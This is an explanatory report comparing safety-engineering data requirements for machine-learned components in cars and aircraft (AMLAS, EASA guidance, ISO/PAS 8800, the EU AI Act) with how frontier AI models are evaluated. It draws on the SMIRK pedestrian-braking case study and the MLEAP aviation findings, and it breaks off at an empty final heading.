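# Applying aviation and automotive machine-learning data requirements to frontier AI evaluations

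## What are learning-assurance data requirements, and what is a frontier evaluation suite?

In safety engineering, a data requirement is a stated property that data must have before anyone relies on it to build or test a machine-learned part of a car, an aircraft or another system that can injure people. Engineers began writing these requirements down when machine-learned software was introduced into such systems. Three documents set them out at length: AMLAS, a method from the University of York; guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator; and ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, also need to know what makes a test trustworthy. They test each model on large collections of questions and tasks, and they rely partly on the results to argue that the model is safe enough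 to release.

### From checking code to checking data

Engineers can check ordinary software against its requirements line by line because somebody wrote each line to do a particular job. *SWE-219*, an entry in NASA's software handbook, gives the example of a program that applies an emergency brake if a sensor reading is above a threshold and an override switch is off. For safety-critical code, NASA requires tests to exercise every outcome of every decision and to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The brake needs three tests. It must fire when the reading is high and the override is off, and it must not fire when only the reading is changed to low or only the override is switched on. If a test fails, the engineer can find the faulty line.

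Suppose a neural network that detects pedestrians ahead in camera images replaces the sensor reading. Its code is mostly multiplication and addition, and nearly all of it runs whatever the image shows. The network distinguishes a pedestrian from a lamp post using a huge table of numbers set during training. No single number corresponds to a requirement, so an engineer who runs all the code learns almost nothing about whether the network meets its requirements.

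The requirement itself is also missing. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, pointed out that the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles assumes somebody has fully specified how each component should behave. They asked what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. A partial rule, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, can help a developer reject some false detections. But people know the category largely from examples, and there may be no full set of rules to write.

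*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) estimates what share of ISO 26262's verification and testing methods still apply to machine learning, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of each no longer apply. With a specification but a model whose workings nobody can interpret, only 26 per cent of the verification methods still apply, compared with 97 per cent of the testing methods. Testing therefore remains more applicable than verification, and the quality of a test of a learned model is limited by the test data.

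Training data also matter because they "encode the requirements", as Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson write in *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data*. A developer who collects only daylight pictures has in effect asked for a detector that works in daylight, whatever the written requirement was. EASA reached a similar position for aviation, where existing methods also started from written requirements. Its remedy is learning assurance, the planned activities that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs as required on new inputs.

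### A pedestrian detector and its three data sets

The detector is an ML component, a machine-learned part of a larger engineered system, in this case a car that brakes for people at crossings. The safety work starts with the car. Its engineers identify a hazard, such as the car hitting someone on a crossing, and work out how the detector could contribute to it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives specific numbers for this example. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position. Because that requirement isn't stated in terms that apply to a neural network, the engineers translate it into ML safety requirements, which are testable demands on the model. The model must detect any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at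 least 0.93 and place them within 5 pixels of their true position. It must do both across the stated range of lighting and whatever the person's pose.

The operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions under which a component is designed to work, defines the stated range. For the detector, it might cover certain types of road, a camera at a given height, and all hours of the day. The data requirements follow from the ODD. If the car will drive at night, the pictures must include streets lit by lamps and country roads lit by headlights. If the camera sits behind the windscreen, aerial photographs of pedestrians at crossings are of no use. Nobody can tell which pictures are missing without a correct and complete definition of the ODD, so EASA treats one as a precondition for good data.

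Hawkins and colleagues then ask for three separate data sets:

- Development data, which the developers use to train the model and adjust its settings.
- Internal test data, which the same team uses to compare candidate models and decide whether one is ready.
- Verification data, which the model meets only after the team has judged it fit for release.

The people who collect verification data look for realistic ways the detector could fail, concentrating on hard conditions inside the ODD. For example, fog, rain, ice and full-beam headlights seldom occur together, so a development set meant to represent normal driving will have few examples of the combination, but the verification set should include it. The contents of the verification set must also stay hidden from the developers.

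All of this goes into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For the detector, the argument goes from the hazard to the requirement, then to the data, and then to the test results, and a sceptical reader can challenge any of these steps.

### How developers test a frontier model

An evaluation suite is the set of tasks, prompts, scoring rules and test environments that a developer uses to support a claim about a model. Frontier developers' suites for severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or cyber-attacks, usually include several kinds of test.

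Question sets are the simplest evaluations. The model answers hundreds or thousands of questions, for example on virology laboratory methods, and its score is the share it gets right. Question sets are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they mostly measure knowledge. In an agent task, the model uses tools to pursue a goal. For example, it might be given a command line on an isolated network and told to break into a machine, and a program checks whether it succeeded. In red-teaming, specialists try to get the model to behave harmfully, often by getting around its safeguards. They report what they achieved, which may be a list of successful attacks without a success rate.

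Human trials come closest to measuring the harm itself. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to attempt a task with or without the model's help, then compare the groups' results to estimate how much the model adds. These trials are slow and expensive, and for the worst harms, volunteers can only attempt a harmless substitute task.

The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its safety framework demands stronger safeguards. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have such frameworks, and in each, crossing a threshold triggers tighter security and deployment controls. The assessment also involves judgement. Under one framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), assessors had to include findings from outside organisations when available.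 The framework also provided for a list of worrying capabilities for which the developer had not yet set exact thresholds, so assessors had no set level to compare those test scores with.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches how these results could become a safety case. It uses an inability argument, namely that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The paper divides this claim into capability red lines and supports each with evaluation reports, red-team reports and a forecast of how far later improvements might raise the model's abilities. The safety objective is a yearly probability below one in ten million of an event that kills 1,000 people or more, and the operational context is access for anyone with a free online account. The sketch is only an illustration, and the paper does not claim that such a case would be sound. Once a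 model has the dangerous ability, the developer must instead show that safeguards hold or that the model will not use that ability.

An inability argument also relies on low scores in dangerous-capability tests, whereas the case for a detector relies on high ones. A detector can look better than it is if its test is too easy. A model can look safer than it is if the task is needlessly hard, the tools are broken, or the testers give up too soon.

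### From a test score to a claim about safety

Both fields rely on the inference that a model with a good test result, whether that means a high score or a low one, will be safe in use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes an example in which the claim goes well beyond the evidence. The claim is that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used". The evidence is that training enforces refusal of disallowed instructions "across tested scenarios", which include only what somebody thought to try.

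In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that, in their reading of the literature on frontier safety cases, a model counts as safe to deploy because its developer could find nothing wrong with it at deployment. Aerospace engineers would not accept that. They trust an aircraft because of decisions made throughout its design to reduce the likelihood of physical harm, and the fact that it did not crash in tests is only one part of the argument. The objection is fair, but while an engine designer can usually explain why a part will hold, the developer of a large neural network mostly cannot give that kind of explanation. The safety argument therefore has to rely more on tests than it does in aerospace, and defects in the test data do more damage.

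Suppose that the detector's test set holds 1,000 pictures, each with one pedestrian, 950 of them taken by day and 50 at night. If the detector finds 98 per cent of the pedestrians in daylight and 40 per cent of those in the dark, it finds 951 of the 1,000, or 95.1 per cent, which is above the required 93 per cent. On a road where three crossings in ten happen after dark, the same detector would find only about 81 per cent. Every figure in the test report is correct, but the test data do not match the conditions in which the car operates. Collecting more pictures at random may not fix this, because, as Salay and colleagues observe, the safety-critical cases are often rare.

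Suppose next that the developers can see the test set. They find the 30 night pictures on which the detector failed, add them to the training data and train again. The score may rise to 98.1 per cent while the detector still misses most people on dark streets it has not seen. Hawkins and colleagues give this as the reason for hiding the verification data from developers, who can always find a model that avoids the failure on a particular picture without necessarily avoiding that kind of failure in general. A team that never trains on the test pictures can run into the same problem more slowly if it tries many models and keeps the one that scores best on those pictures.

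A test set can match road conditions, stay secret and still measure the wrong thing. If it records only whether the detector found a person somewhere in the picture, a detector that places someone on the pavement when they are standing in the lane scores a hit, even though the car does not brake. Hawkins and colleagues therefore require performance measures that relate to the outputs the safety assessment has identified as dangerous, and they do not accept generic accuracy as a substitute. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built a full safety case for a pedestrian detector in a simulated car, and in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* they cite the same warning from earlier work. They add that many safety violations do not show up in tests of the model alone, so they also tested the detector inside the running braking system.

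Data requirements exist to prevent failures like these, but copying their wording into a frontier developer's checklist would achieve little. A requirement can be applied meaningfully to a frontier suite only if it meets four conditions. It must be possible to state it in terms of what the suite contains. Someone, preferably outside the developer, must be able to check it. A bad suite must be able to fail it. And meeting it must make the safety claim more probable, so that a good result from a suite that meets the requirement is stronger evidence of safety than the same result from a suite nobody has checked: P(safe | good result, requirement met) > P(safe | good result). The detector's rule about light conditions does well on all four, since an auditor can count the night pictures, a daylight-only set fails, and a pass removes one known way for the score to mislead. A rule that test data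 be "of high quality" is easy to state, but nobody could check it, so any developer could claim to meet it. A rule that every picture be smaller than two megabytes meets the first three conditions but not the fourth, because file size has no bearing on whether the car will stop.

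## What do AMLAS, EASA and ISO/PAS 8800 require of data, and whom do they bind?

None of the three documents is law. AMLAS is a method that the University of York offers for anyone to use. The EASA text previews what the aviation regulator expects to ask for, and ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification that the car industry wrote for its own use. An engineer following any of them would check much the same things about a data set: whether it matches the place of use, whether it covers what varies there, whether its labels are right, and whether the developers have already seen the test data. But some of the same words mean different things in different documents, and a test set that satisfies AMLAS can fall short of what EASA asks for.

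### AMLAS: six stages and a paper trail

AMLAS divides the work on an ML component into six stages. Engineers first decide which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet. They translate those into ML safety requirements, then assemble the data, train the model, verify it, and finally install it in the real system and test it there. At the end of each stage they fill in a template for one part of the safety case. After a bad result, they may have to go back to any earlier stage.

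The third stage deals with data, and Hawkins and colleagues ask the team to produce four kinds of document alongside the three data sets:

- The data requirements state what the data must be like.
- A justification report explains why data of that kind would make it possible to build a model that meets the ML safety requirements.
- A data generation log records the decisions the team made while collecting, cleaning and supplementing the data.
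- The validation results compare the finished data sets with the requirements and justify any shortfall.

The requirements must cover the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Relevance is how well the data match the intended operating domain, and completeness is how well they cover the ways that domain varies. Accuracy concerns the samples and their labels, and balance concerns the number of samples of each kind.

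*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical road-sign detector as an example. When the car is within 80 metres of a stop sign, the detector must locate the sign correctly in 95 per cent of video frames. False reports of a stop sign must occur in fewer than 1 per cent of frames. The engineers turn these requirements into a minimum score that the model must reach across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.

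They then write five data requirements. Two concern relevance. The images must resemble those from the car's camera, and every sign must be one found on British roads. For accuracy, the box a labeller draws must enclose the whole sign, even if something obscures part of it. For balance, the data must include equal numbers of samples of each sign in the highway code. For completeness, the data must include every viable combination of the listed conditions.

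In the example, the available images were taken in Germany with a different camera. The team argues that the camera is comparable and has the same resolution, and it removes signs that aren't used in Britain. Too few images show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones. Several warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife are also rare, so the team merges them into a single class to make the class sizes more even.

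The requirement was an equal number of samples for each sign, but after the merger the numbers are equal only for each class. The car may not need to know which animal a sign depicts, in which case the merger does no harm, but somebody has to argue that. AMLAS permits a gap between the data and the requirement as long as the team justifies it in writing. An outside reader can use the log and the validation results to find the decision and object to it.

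The four properties came from a 2019 survey of the machine-learning literature by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson. They summarise what researchers had found to matter when building models, and were not derived from a study of accidents. One of the open questions Paterson and colleagues list is how to justify these properties from a safety perspective. So the list is a reasonable starting point for other kinds of model, but there is no proof that it is the right list even for cars.

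#### How the data argument supports the safety case

An AMLAS safety case is a tree of claims. The top claim is that the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment. A lower claim is that the model satisfies its ML safety requirements, and the verification results directly support that claim.

Hawkins and colleagues attach the data argument to the side of the main argument tree, at an assurance claim point, which marks a place where a reader needs a further reason to trust what the argument relies on. The claim there is that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. Two smaller claims support it. The first is that the data requirements are good enough, and the justification report provides the evidence. The second is that the data sets meet those requirements, and the validation results, read together with the generation log, provide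 the evidence.

Hawkins and colleagues state that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements. Meeting every data requirement gives readers a reason to believe a team's test results, but those results must still show that the model meets its safety requirements. Good data also won't help if the engineers identified the wrong hazards at the start. AMLAS assumes that the system's safety engineers identified the hazards correctly and leaves the proof of this to the wider safety case.

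The 2021 AMLAS guidance concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and on models that finish training before they go into use. In a footnote, Paterson and colleagues add that they are mainly concerned with traditional components such as image classifiers, as opposed to large language models. Applying AMLAS to a frontier model therefore extends it beyond its stated purpose.

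### EASA: two rounds of verification

Aviation engineers often draw a project as a V. They work down from the aircraft's requirements to the design of each part, then back up through tests of the parts, the systems and the whole aircraft. Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper (March 2024) turns the V into a W for learned components. Engineers write the requirements, prepare the data, train the model and verify it. They then convert the trained model into the version that will run on the target hardware, which EASA calls the inference model. They verify that version too, because conversion can alter the model's behaviour, for example when the hardware uses less precise arithmetic.

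EASA writes its expectations as numbered objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval. Under most of them it adds an "anticipated" means of compliance, a method that it expects to accept. Four groups of objectives matter most for data and testing:

- DA-03 and DA-04 cover requirements. The applicant defines the parameters of the ODD and then states the quality requirements for all data used in training, testing and verification.
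- DM-01 to DM-07 cover data management. The applicant collects data in line with the ODD, labels and prepares them, divides them into three sets, and checks them against the requirements throughout.
- LM-08 to LM-14 cover verification of the trained model.
- IMP-08 to IMP-11 cover verification of the inference model, including its behaviour once installed in the larger component.

EASA's DA-04 has a wider list of data requirements than AMLAS. It includes relevance, accuracy, completeness and representativeness, as well as the origin of the data, the labelling process, format and resolution, traceability, protection against corruption, and independence between the data sets. EASA started from ED-76A, an existing standard for processing aeronautical data, which explains some of the less familiar items, such as timeliness, meaning confidence that the data apply to the period of intended use.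 An out-of-date runway position in a navigation database is dangerous even if it was accurate when recorded.

EASA's verification objectives require more than a single performance score. Under LM-09, the applicant measures performance on the test set and passes the result back to the safety assessment. Six other objectives apply to the same trained model. LM-08 covers its systematic errors and its sensitivity to changes in the training data. LM-10 requires the applicant to test the individual requirements and confirm by analysis that the test cases cover all of them. Under LM-11, the applicant checks whether small disturbances in training would have produced a very different model. Under LM-12, it checks that small disturbances in the input, such as sensor noise, do not disrupt the output anywhere in the ODD. LM-13 covers adverse conditions, including inputs unlike the training data and inputs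 designed to cause errors. Under LM-14, the applicant uses the test data to check its earlier estimate of how far performance in service could differ from performance in development.

Some of EASA's objectives are hard to meet. EASA concedes that completeness must be assessed case by case and that most cases need extensive expert judgement. It expects to refine several of its methods using research projects and industry standards. A joint working group of EUROCAE and SAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has been drafting one such standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324.

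Issue 02 applies to systems that assist a human or work in a team with one. It excludes models that continue learning in service, which EASA says it will not accept at this stage. On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03, with comments open until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. It also addresses "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. Issue 03 is the last concept paper planned under EASA's current AI roadmap.

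### ISO/PAS 8800: a data set with its own life cycle

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It covers AI in the safety-related electrical and electronic systems of series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and it builds on two older standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a faulty memory chip that makes the pedestrian detector miss someone. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when the network fails to recognise a person in fog although the camera and computer are working. A learned component can cause both kinds of hazard, so ISO/PAS 8800 addresses hardware faults, systematic errors and outputs that are not good enough.

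ISO/PAS 8800 treats a data set much as engineers treat a physical part. The team writes requirements for the data set, designs it, builds it, verifies that it meets the requirements and validates that it serves its purpose. The team also analyses how faults in the data set could lead to unsafe behaviour, and maintains the data set after release. For the pedestrian detector, maintenance might mean adding people on electric scooters if few people rode them when the team took its first pictures. AMLAS also allows engineers to return to the data, but a maintenance phase makes somebody responsible for doing so.

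ISO/PAS 8800's list of safety-related data-set properties includes accuracy, completeness, representativeness, independence, integrity, traceability, verifiability and temporality. Many of these properties also appear in the other two documents. However, the overlap with AMLAS is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent lists would be, because Paterson and colleagues name the draft of ISO/PAS 8800 among the industry guidance that AMLAS supported.

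ISO sells the full text of ISO/PAS 8800, so its exact definitions are harder for outsiders to check than those of AMLAS and EASA, which are free to read. The wording may also change. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full international standard. On 10 February 2026, one national catalogue listed ISO/PAS 8800 at the stage code for "to be revised".

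### Where the same word means different things

The table compares the three documents property by property. For ISO/PAS 8800 it gives the nearest heading in the specification's list.

| Property | AMLAS | EASA, Issue 02 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How closely the data match the intended operating domain, including its sensors | Support for the intended use, which EASA explains in one place as completeness and representativeness | Representativeness |
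| Completeness | Coverage of the measurable ways in which the domain varies | Sufficient coverage of the entire ODD, with the data requirements defining "sufficient" | Completeness |
| Proportions | "Balance": ideally, equal numbers of each class, with attention to other important features | "Representativeness": a distribution similar to that in the intended application | Representativeness |
| Accuracy | Samples and labels agree with the truth | The same idea, also called correctness, with attention to errors from sensors, sampling and cleaning | Accuracy |
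| Independence | A rule for verification: developers do not see the data, and a separate team may be necessary | No shared data and a degree of statistical independence; separately, a division of responsibilities between people | Independence |
| Traceability | No separate data property; the generation log and the safety case hold the links | A record of each item's path from its origin through every stage of processing | Traceability |

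The largest disagreement concerns proportions. The pedestrian detector described earlier finds 98 per cent of people by day and 40 per cent in the dark, on a road where three crossings in ten happen after dark. On a representative set of 1,000 pictures, 700 from the day and 300 from the night, it would score 80.6 per cent. On a balanced set, with 500 of each, it would score 69 per cent. The representative score estimates how often the detector will succeed on that road. The balanced score is a poorer estimate of that, but the balanced set has 200 more night pictures for investigating the failures. A report that gives either score without describing the proportions could mislead.

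AMLAS also no longer asks for a balanced test set. In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues told teams to check all three data sets for relevance, completeness and balance, but also to concentrate the verification data on difficult cases. Those instructions are in tension, because a set full of fog and ice does not have the proportions of ordinary driving. Paterson and colleagues now require verification data to be accurate and relevant, but not balanced or complete. EASA, by contrast, asks applicants to pay attention to the completeness and representativeness of each of the three sets, including the test set.

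Evaluation suites consist of test data, so two of the four properties no longer apply to them under the 2025 version of AMLAS. A suite of unusually hard cases is a good way to find faults, but its overall score does not estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. An applicant who wanted both to find faults and to estimate that rate could build two test sets. Alternatively, they could label every item with its conditions and weight the results afterwards, provided that each condition had enough items.

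EASA and AMLAS each divide data into three sets, but they divide it differently. EASA's sets are training data, validation data for tuning the model, and test data for verifying it. AMLAS groups training and validation data together as development data, then adds internal test data and verification data. An AMLAS project therefore has four sets by EASA's count. A team could follow EASA's division exactly and still have no separate data for comparing candidate models before the final test.

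The term "validation" causes similar confusion. In machine learning, developers use a validation set to tune a model, while in AMLAS, validating data means checking that the data meet the requirements set for them. An auditor who asks a frontier developer for "validation results" could receive either the model's results on a validation set or the results of checks on the data.

### Who has to comply

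AMLAS uses "shall" for every required step, but its title page describes the material as guidance only, and it binds only those who choose to follow it. It can become binding on others if an organisation requires it, for example if a hospital makes an AMLAS safety case a condition of buying a diagnostic system. The National Health Service in England has published supplementary guidance on using AMLAS in healthcare, which makes such a condition easier to write.

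ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary too. Carmakers can require suppliers to follow it by contract, and a manufacturer may follow it so that it can show after an accident that it kept to the industry's current practice. Neither reason applies to the developer of a general-purpose model unless that developer supplies something for a car.

EASA's Concept Paper has more weight because a regulator wrote it, though EASA says in the foreword that it is not yet definitive or detailed guidance. Meeting its objectives does not guarantee approval, but EASA can refer to them in an individual certification project through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how the agency and the applicant will deal with a particular issue. A company with such a project therefore has good reason to take the paper into account.

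On 10 November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on a proposed formal rule, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, and comments closed in March 2026. EASA describes it as a new set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act. Adoption alone would not make every sentence a legal duty. In aircraft certification, EASA's specifications normally bind a manufacturer once they form part of the agreed basis for certifying its product.

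#### Article 10 of the AI Act

EASA is responding to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 10, which covers data, requires training, validation and testing data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete in view of the system's intended purpose. They must also suit the geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Providers must examine the data for bias and identify gaps, and their data governance must cover how they collected the data and where it came from.

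An engineer familiar with AMLAS or EASA's guidance would recognise nearly all of this. For high-risk systems developed without training a model, Article 10 applies its data-quality rules only to the testing data. European law therefore already treats relevance, representativeness and completeness as requirements that can apply to a test independently of training.

The Act's high-risk requirements apply to aircraft and cars indirectly, through each sector's own legislation. The Act requires lawmakers to take them into account when they write new rules for those sectors. Article 108 sets out this duty for aviation, and EASA's proposal is a step towards carrying it out. Aircraft manufacturers are then bound through the aviation rules.

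#### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The Act covers frontier models in a separate chapter. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a model is presumed to belong to this category if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. It must also assess those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

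Article 10 describes the data, whereas Article 55 describes testing. The difference arises because Article 10 can define a complete data set "in view of the intended purpose" of a high-risk system, but a general-purpose model has no comparable purpose. Article 55 therefore refers to systemic risks and the state of the art. The state of the art changes as practice changes, and it sets a low standard wherever the best available practice is poor.

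The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, adds some detail. Signing is voluntary, but providers may rely on the code to show that they meet Article 55 until a harmonised European standard exists. Its safety and security chapter calls for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the test measures what the evaluators think it measures. External validity means that the result is informative about behaviour outside the test, which is close to what AMLAS calls relevance. Reproducibility would require many of the records that EASA wants for traceability.

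The code also requires evaluators to try hard enough to draw out the model's abilities that a low score does not merely reflect a weak attempt. None of the data properties is equivalent to this requirement. Safety engineers need such a rule less for a pedestrian detector, because its safety case relies on high scores.

The code's provisions on independence mainly concern who evaluates the model. Signatories are expected to bring in qualified external evaluators, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. An external evaluator could still use a public question set that was in the model's training data, which EASA's rule against shared data would forbid.

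These duties can apply to the same product. If a company uses a frontier model to build a tool for screening job applicants, the tool is generally a high-risk system, and Article 10 governs the data the company uses to test it. Article 55 requires the frontier model's developer to evaluate the model for systemic risks, but it does not require the test items to be complete or representative.

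## How have the requirements worked on the systems they were written for?

The fullest record of the requirements in use comes from SMIRK, a simulated pedestrian-braking system for which Borg and colleagues wrote a complete AMLAS safety case. They published the code, data and test results, so outsiders can check whether the system met its requirements. The evidence from aviation is more limited, consisting mainly of a research project on methods and a few slow-moving applications for approval.

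### An emergency brake in a simulated car

SMIRK uses a radar and a camera. When the radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and the car brakes only if it does. This second check, which the team calls a safety cage, is there because braking for nothing is also dangerous. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses, but cannot counteract a sudden stop.

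The team chose a small ODD: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The car's top speed is 70 km/h. Even for this road, the safety case included all 34 items that AMLAS prescribes.

Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements under the four AMLAS properties. Seven concern relevance, for example that every image must show a road from a vehicle's viewpoint. Seven concern completeness, such as covering all distances from 10 to 100 metres. Three concern balance, including balance by gender and age. The other three concern accuracy, for example that a box around a pedestrian may be no more than 10 per cent larger than necessary. The team adapted many of these requirements from earlier work that asked for "sufficient" coverage, and replaced that word to make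 them more specific.

The simulator made such requirements unusually easy to meet. Scripts ran each of eight human figures through 616 scenarios, 4,928 in all, varying the figure's speed, angle and distance. Another 100 scenarios showed shapes such as cones and cubes. The simulator also generated the labels, so nobody had to draw boxes by hand.

The team then divided the figures among the three data sets so that each set showed different people. The training images showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. The 208,884 verification images showed a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, and engineers who had not helped build the model ran the verification. The new figures and independent engineers made this a real test, but dividing the figures also left only one for each demographic group, so a result for "children" comes from one simulated boy.

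To set the proportions, the team had to decide what the data should represent. People under 20 make up 23 per cent of Sweden's population and 27 per cent of the pedestrians in accidents, but only 12 per cent of those in deadly accidents. The team modelled its data on the deadly accidents, with 12.5 per cent children, and then raised the share of women from 31 to 37.5 per cent for fairness. A data set based on the population figures would have been quite different, and the team could equally have called it representative.

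The table gives the main results on the verification data.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% in the test tables | 0.13% | 2.3% |

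Keeping the verification data separate exposed two problems. The team had set the detector's confidence threshold on data whose only non-human object was a cylinder. With that data, the detector stayed within the limit on false detections, but it exceeded the limit on the verification data, partly because it mistook pyramids for people. The safety cage rejected every shape, but it also rejected many people. Within 80 metres, it removed 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones. On the internal test data, it had removed only 20 correct detections, so the problem was hard to see there.

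Nearly all the lost detections were of the construction worker. Over all distances, the cage raised the number of images in which SMIRK missed him from 54 to 2,600, while the number for the businesswoman rose only from 74 to 87. Nobody in the training data wore work clothes, which may be why the cage treated him as an anomaly. Borg and colleagues single out children as the most troublesome group, but most of the problems with children arose beyond 80 metres, outside the required range. The published counts imply that, within 50 metres, the complete system missed the construction worker in 8 to 9 per cent of images. If the 7 per cent limit applied to him separately, as Borg and colleagues apply it to children, the system would fail. In their log of erroneous behaviour, they discuss children and partly hidden pedestrians but do not mention the construction worker.

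For the last row of the table, the written requirement allows repeated misses of people in 1 per cent of sequences, but the test tables allow 3 per cent. The complete system scored 2.3 per cent, so it fails under the written limit. The detector alone fails a different requirement because it makes too many false detections. Under the written limit, then, neither version of SMIRK meets all its requirements, although Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK does.

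In the running car, SMIRK began to brake in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, which the team had chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. It never braked for a shape. The car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres ahead ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second, and the brakes barely slowed the car. Both scenarios count as passes because the test measured only whether braking began.

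Some of the difficulties Borg and colleagues report would arise in any project of this kind. Newcomers struggled with the scoring, because a detection of a real pedestrian counts as false if the predicted box overlaps the true one too little. The safety cage was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off within 10 metres. Industrial partners feared liability, so the team removed most records of which partner had done what, even though the project was meant to demonstrate traceability. Other difficulties came from the simulator. Nothing appears in a simulated scene unless somebody adds it, and the team found no good way to specify what scenes without pedestrians should contain. Borg and colleagues expect the data-management and deployment stages to change most in a real vehicle.

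### A stop sign on paper and a hazard in the clinic

The road-sign detector described by Paterson and colleagues is hypothetical, so it has no measured results. In their example, engineers replace separate limits on missed stop signs, false reports and position errors with a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines all three kinds of error, so a model could reach 0.90 by doing very well on one kind and badly on another. The engineers would therefore have to show that a model with that score also meets the original limits. Paterson and colleagues describe this check but do not carry it out, and their graph of the detector's performance in fog is only illustrative.

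They also list applications of AMLAS to real systems. One of these systems recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. The first two stages of AMLAS were the hard ones for this system, because the illness and the hospital setting are so uncertain that clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together what would count as an unsafe recommendation.

Another application, already in clinical use, supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer. After deployment, a hazard emerged that nobody had identified during design. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancer but mark too little of the tissue. This discovery led to a review of the hazard analysis. Until then, the data requirements had been based on an incomplete list of hazards. Paterson and colleagues say the published studies provide "some evidence of applicability", mostly for supervised learning.

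### What MLEAP found for aviation

Applicants to EASA need methods for showing that their data are complete and representative. From May 2022 to May 2024, Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for such methods in the Machine Learning Application Approval project. EASA's *MLEAP*, the executive summary of the final report, presents the findings as the contractors' opinion, not the agency's.

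The consortium worked on three applications. One model had to detect dents and lightning damage on aircraft, with a target of 95 per cent accuracy. Another had to reproduce the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The third transcribed air-traffic controllers' spoken instructions, with a target word error rate of 10 per cent regardless of background noise, accent or rate of speech.

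The consortium tried academic methods and commercial tools for assessing completeness and representativeness, first on small data sets and then on larger ones. It dismissed few of them, but none measured either property directly. Most relied on general quantities, such as entropy (which indicates how varied the data are) or the similarity between samples, and an expert had to interpret the output. The ODD can guide data collection in advance, and the trained model's errors can show where the data need more work.

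These methods gave usable results for tables and images. For speech, the consortium applied them to embeddings (lists of numbers that represent each recording) and learned nothing helpful. The consortium considers classification systems reasonably well covered and transcription much less so. Transcription was the project's only language task, and it is easier to score than much of what people ask of a frontier model because every recording comes with a correct transcript.

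The consortium also tested generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data. The bounds were tight enough to support confidence that moderately sized networks would maintain their test performance, but were inconclusive for deep networks. Two techniques meant to reduce the effect of unbalanced data on the ACAS Xu model did not clearly improve generalisation.

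For robustness and stability, the consortium compared three families of methods and recommends combining them:

- Formal methods prove that a network behaves as required over a range of inputs, but for most networks they can do so only in the neighbourhood of a particular input.
- Statistical methods calculate performance measures on test data. They suit the widest range of properties, although no test set can sample every possible input.
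- Empirical methods include benchmarks, field trials and human judgement of outputs when nobody can list the correct answers beforehand. The consortium calls them perhaps the most practical, but they give less confidence than the other two, and it suggests them for applications of low criticality.

Red-teaming and human grading of a frontier model's answers most resemble the empirical family. Developers use them as evidence about biological weapons and cyber-attacks, where criticality is high.

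### The wait for a first approval

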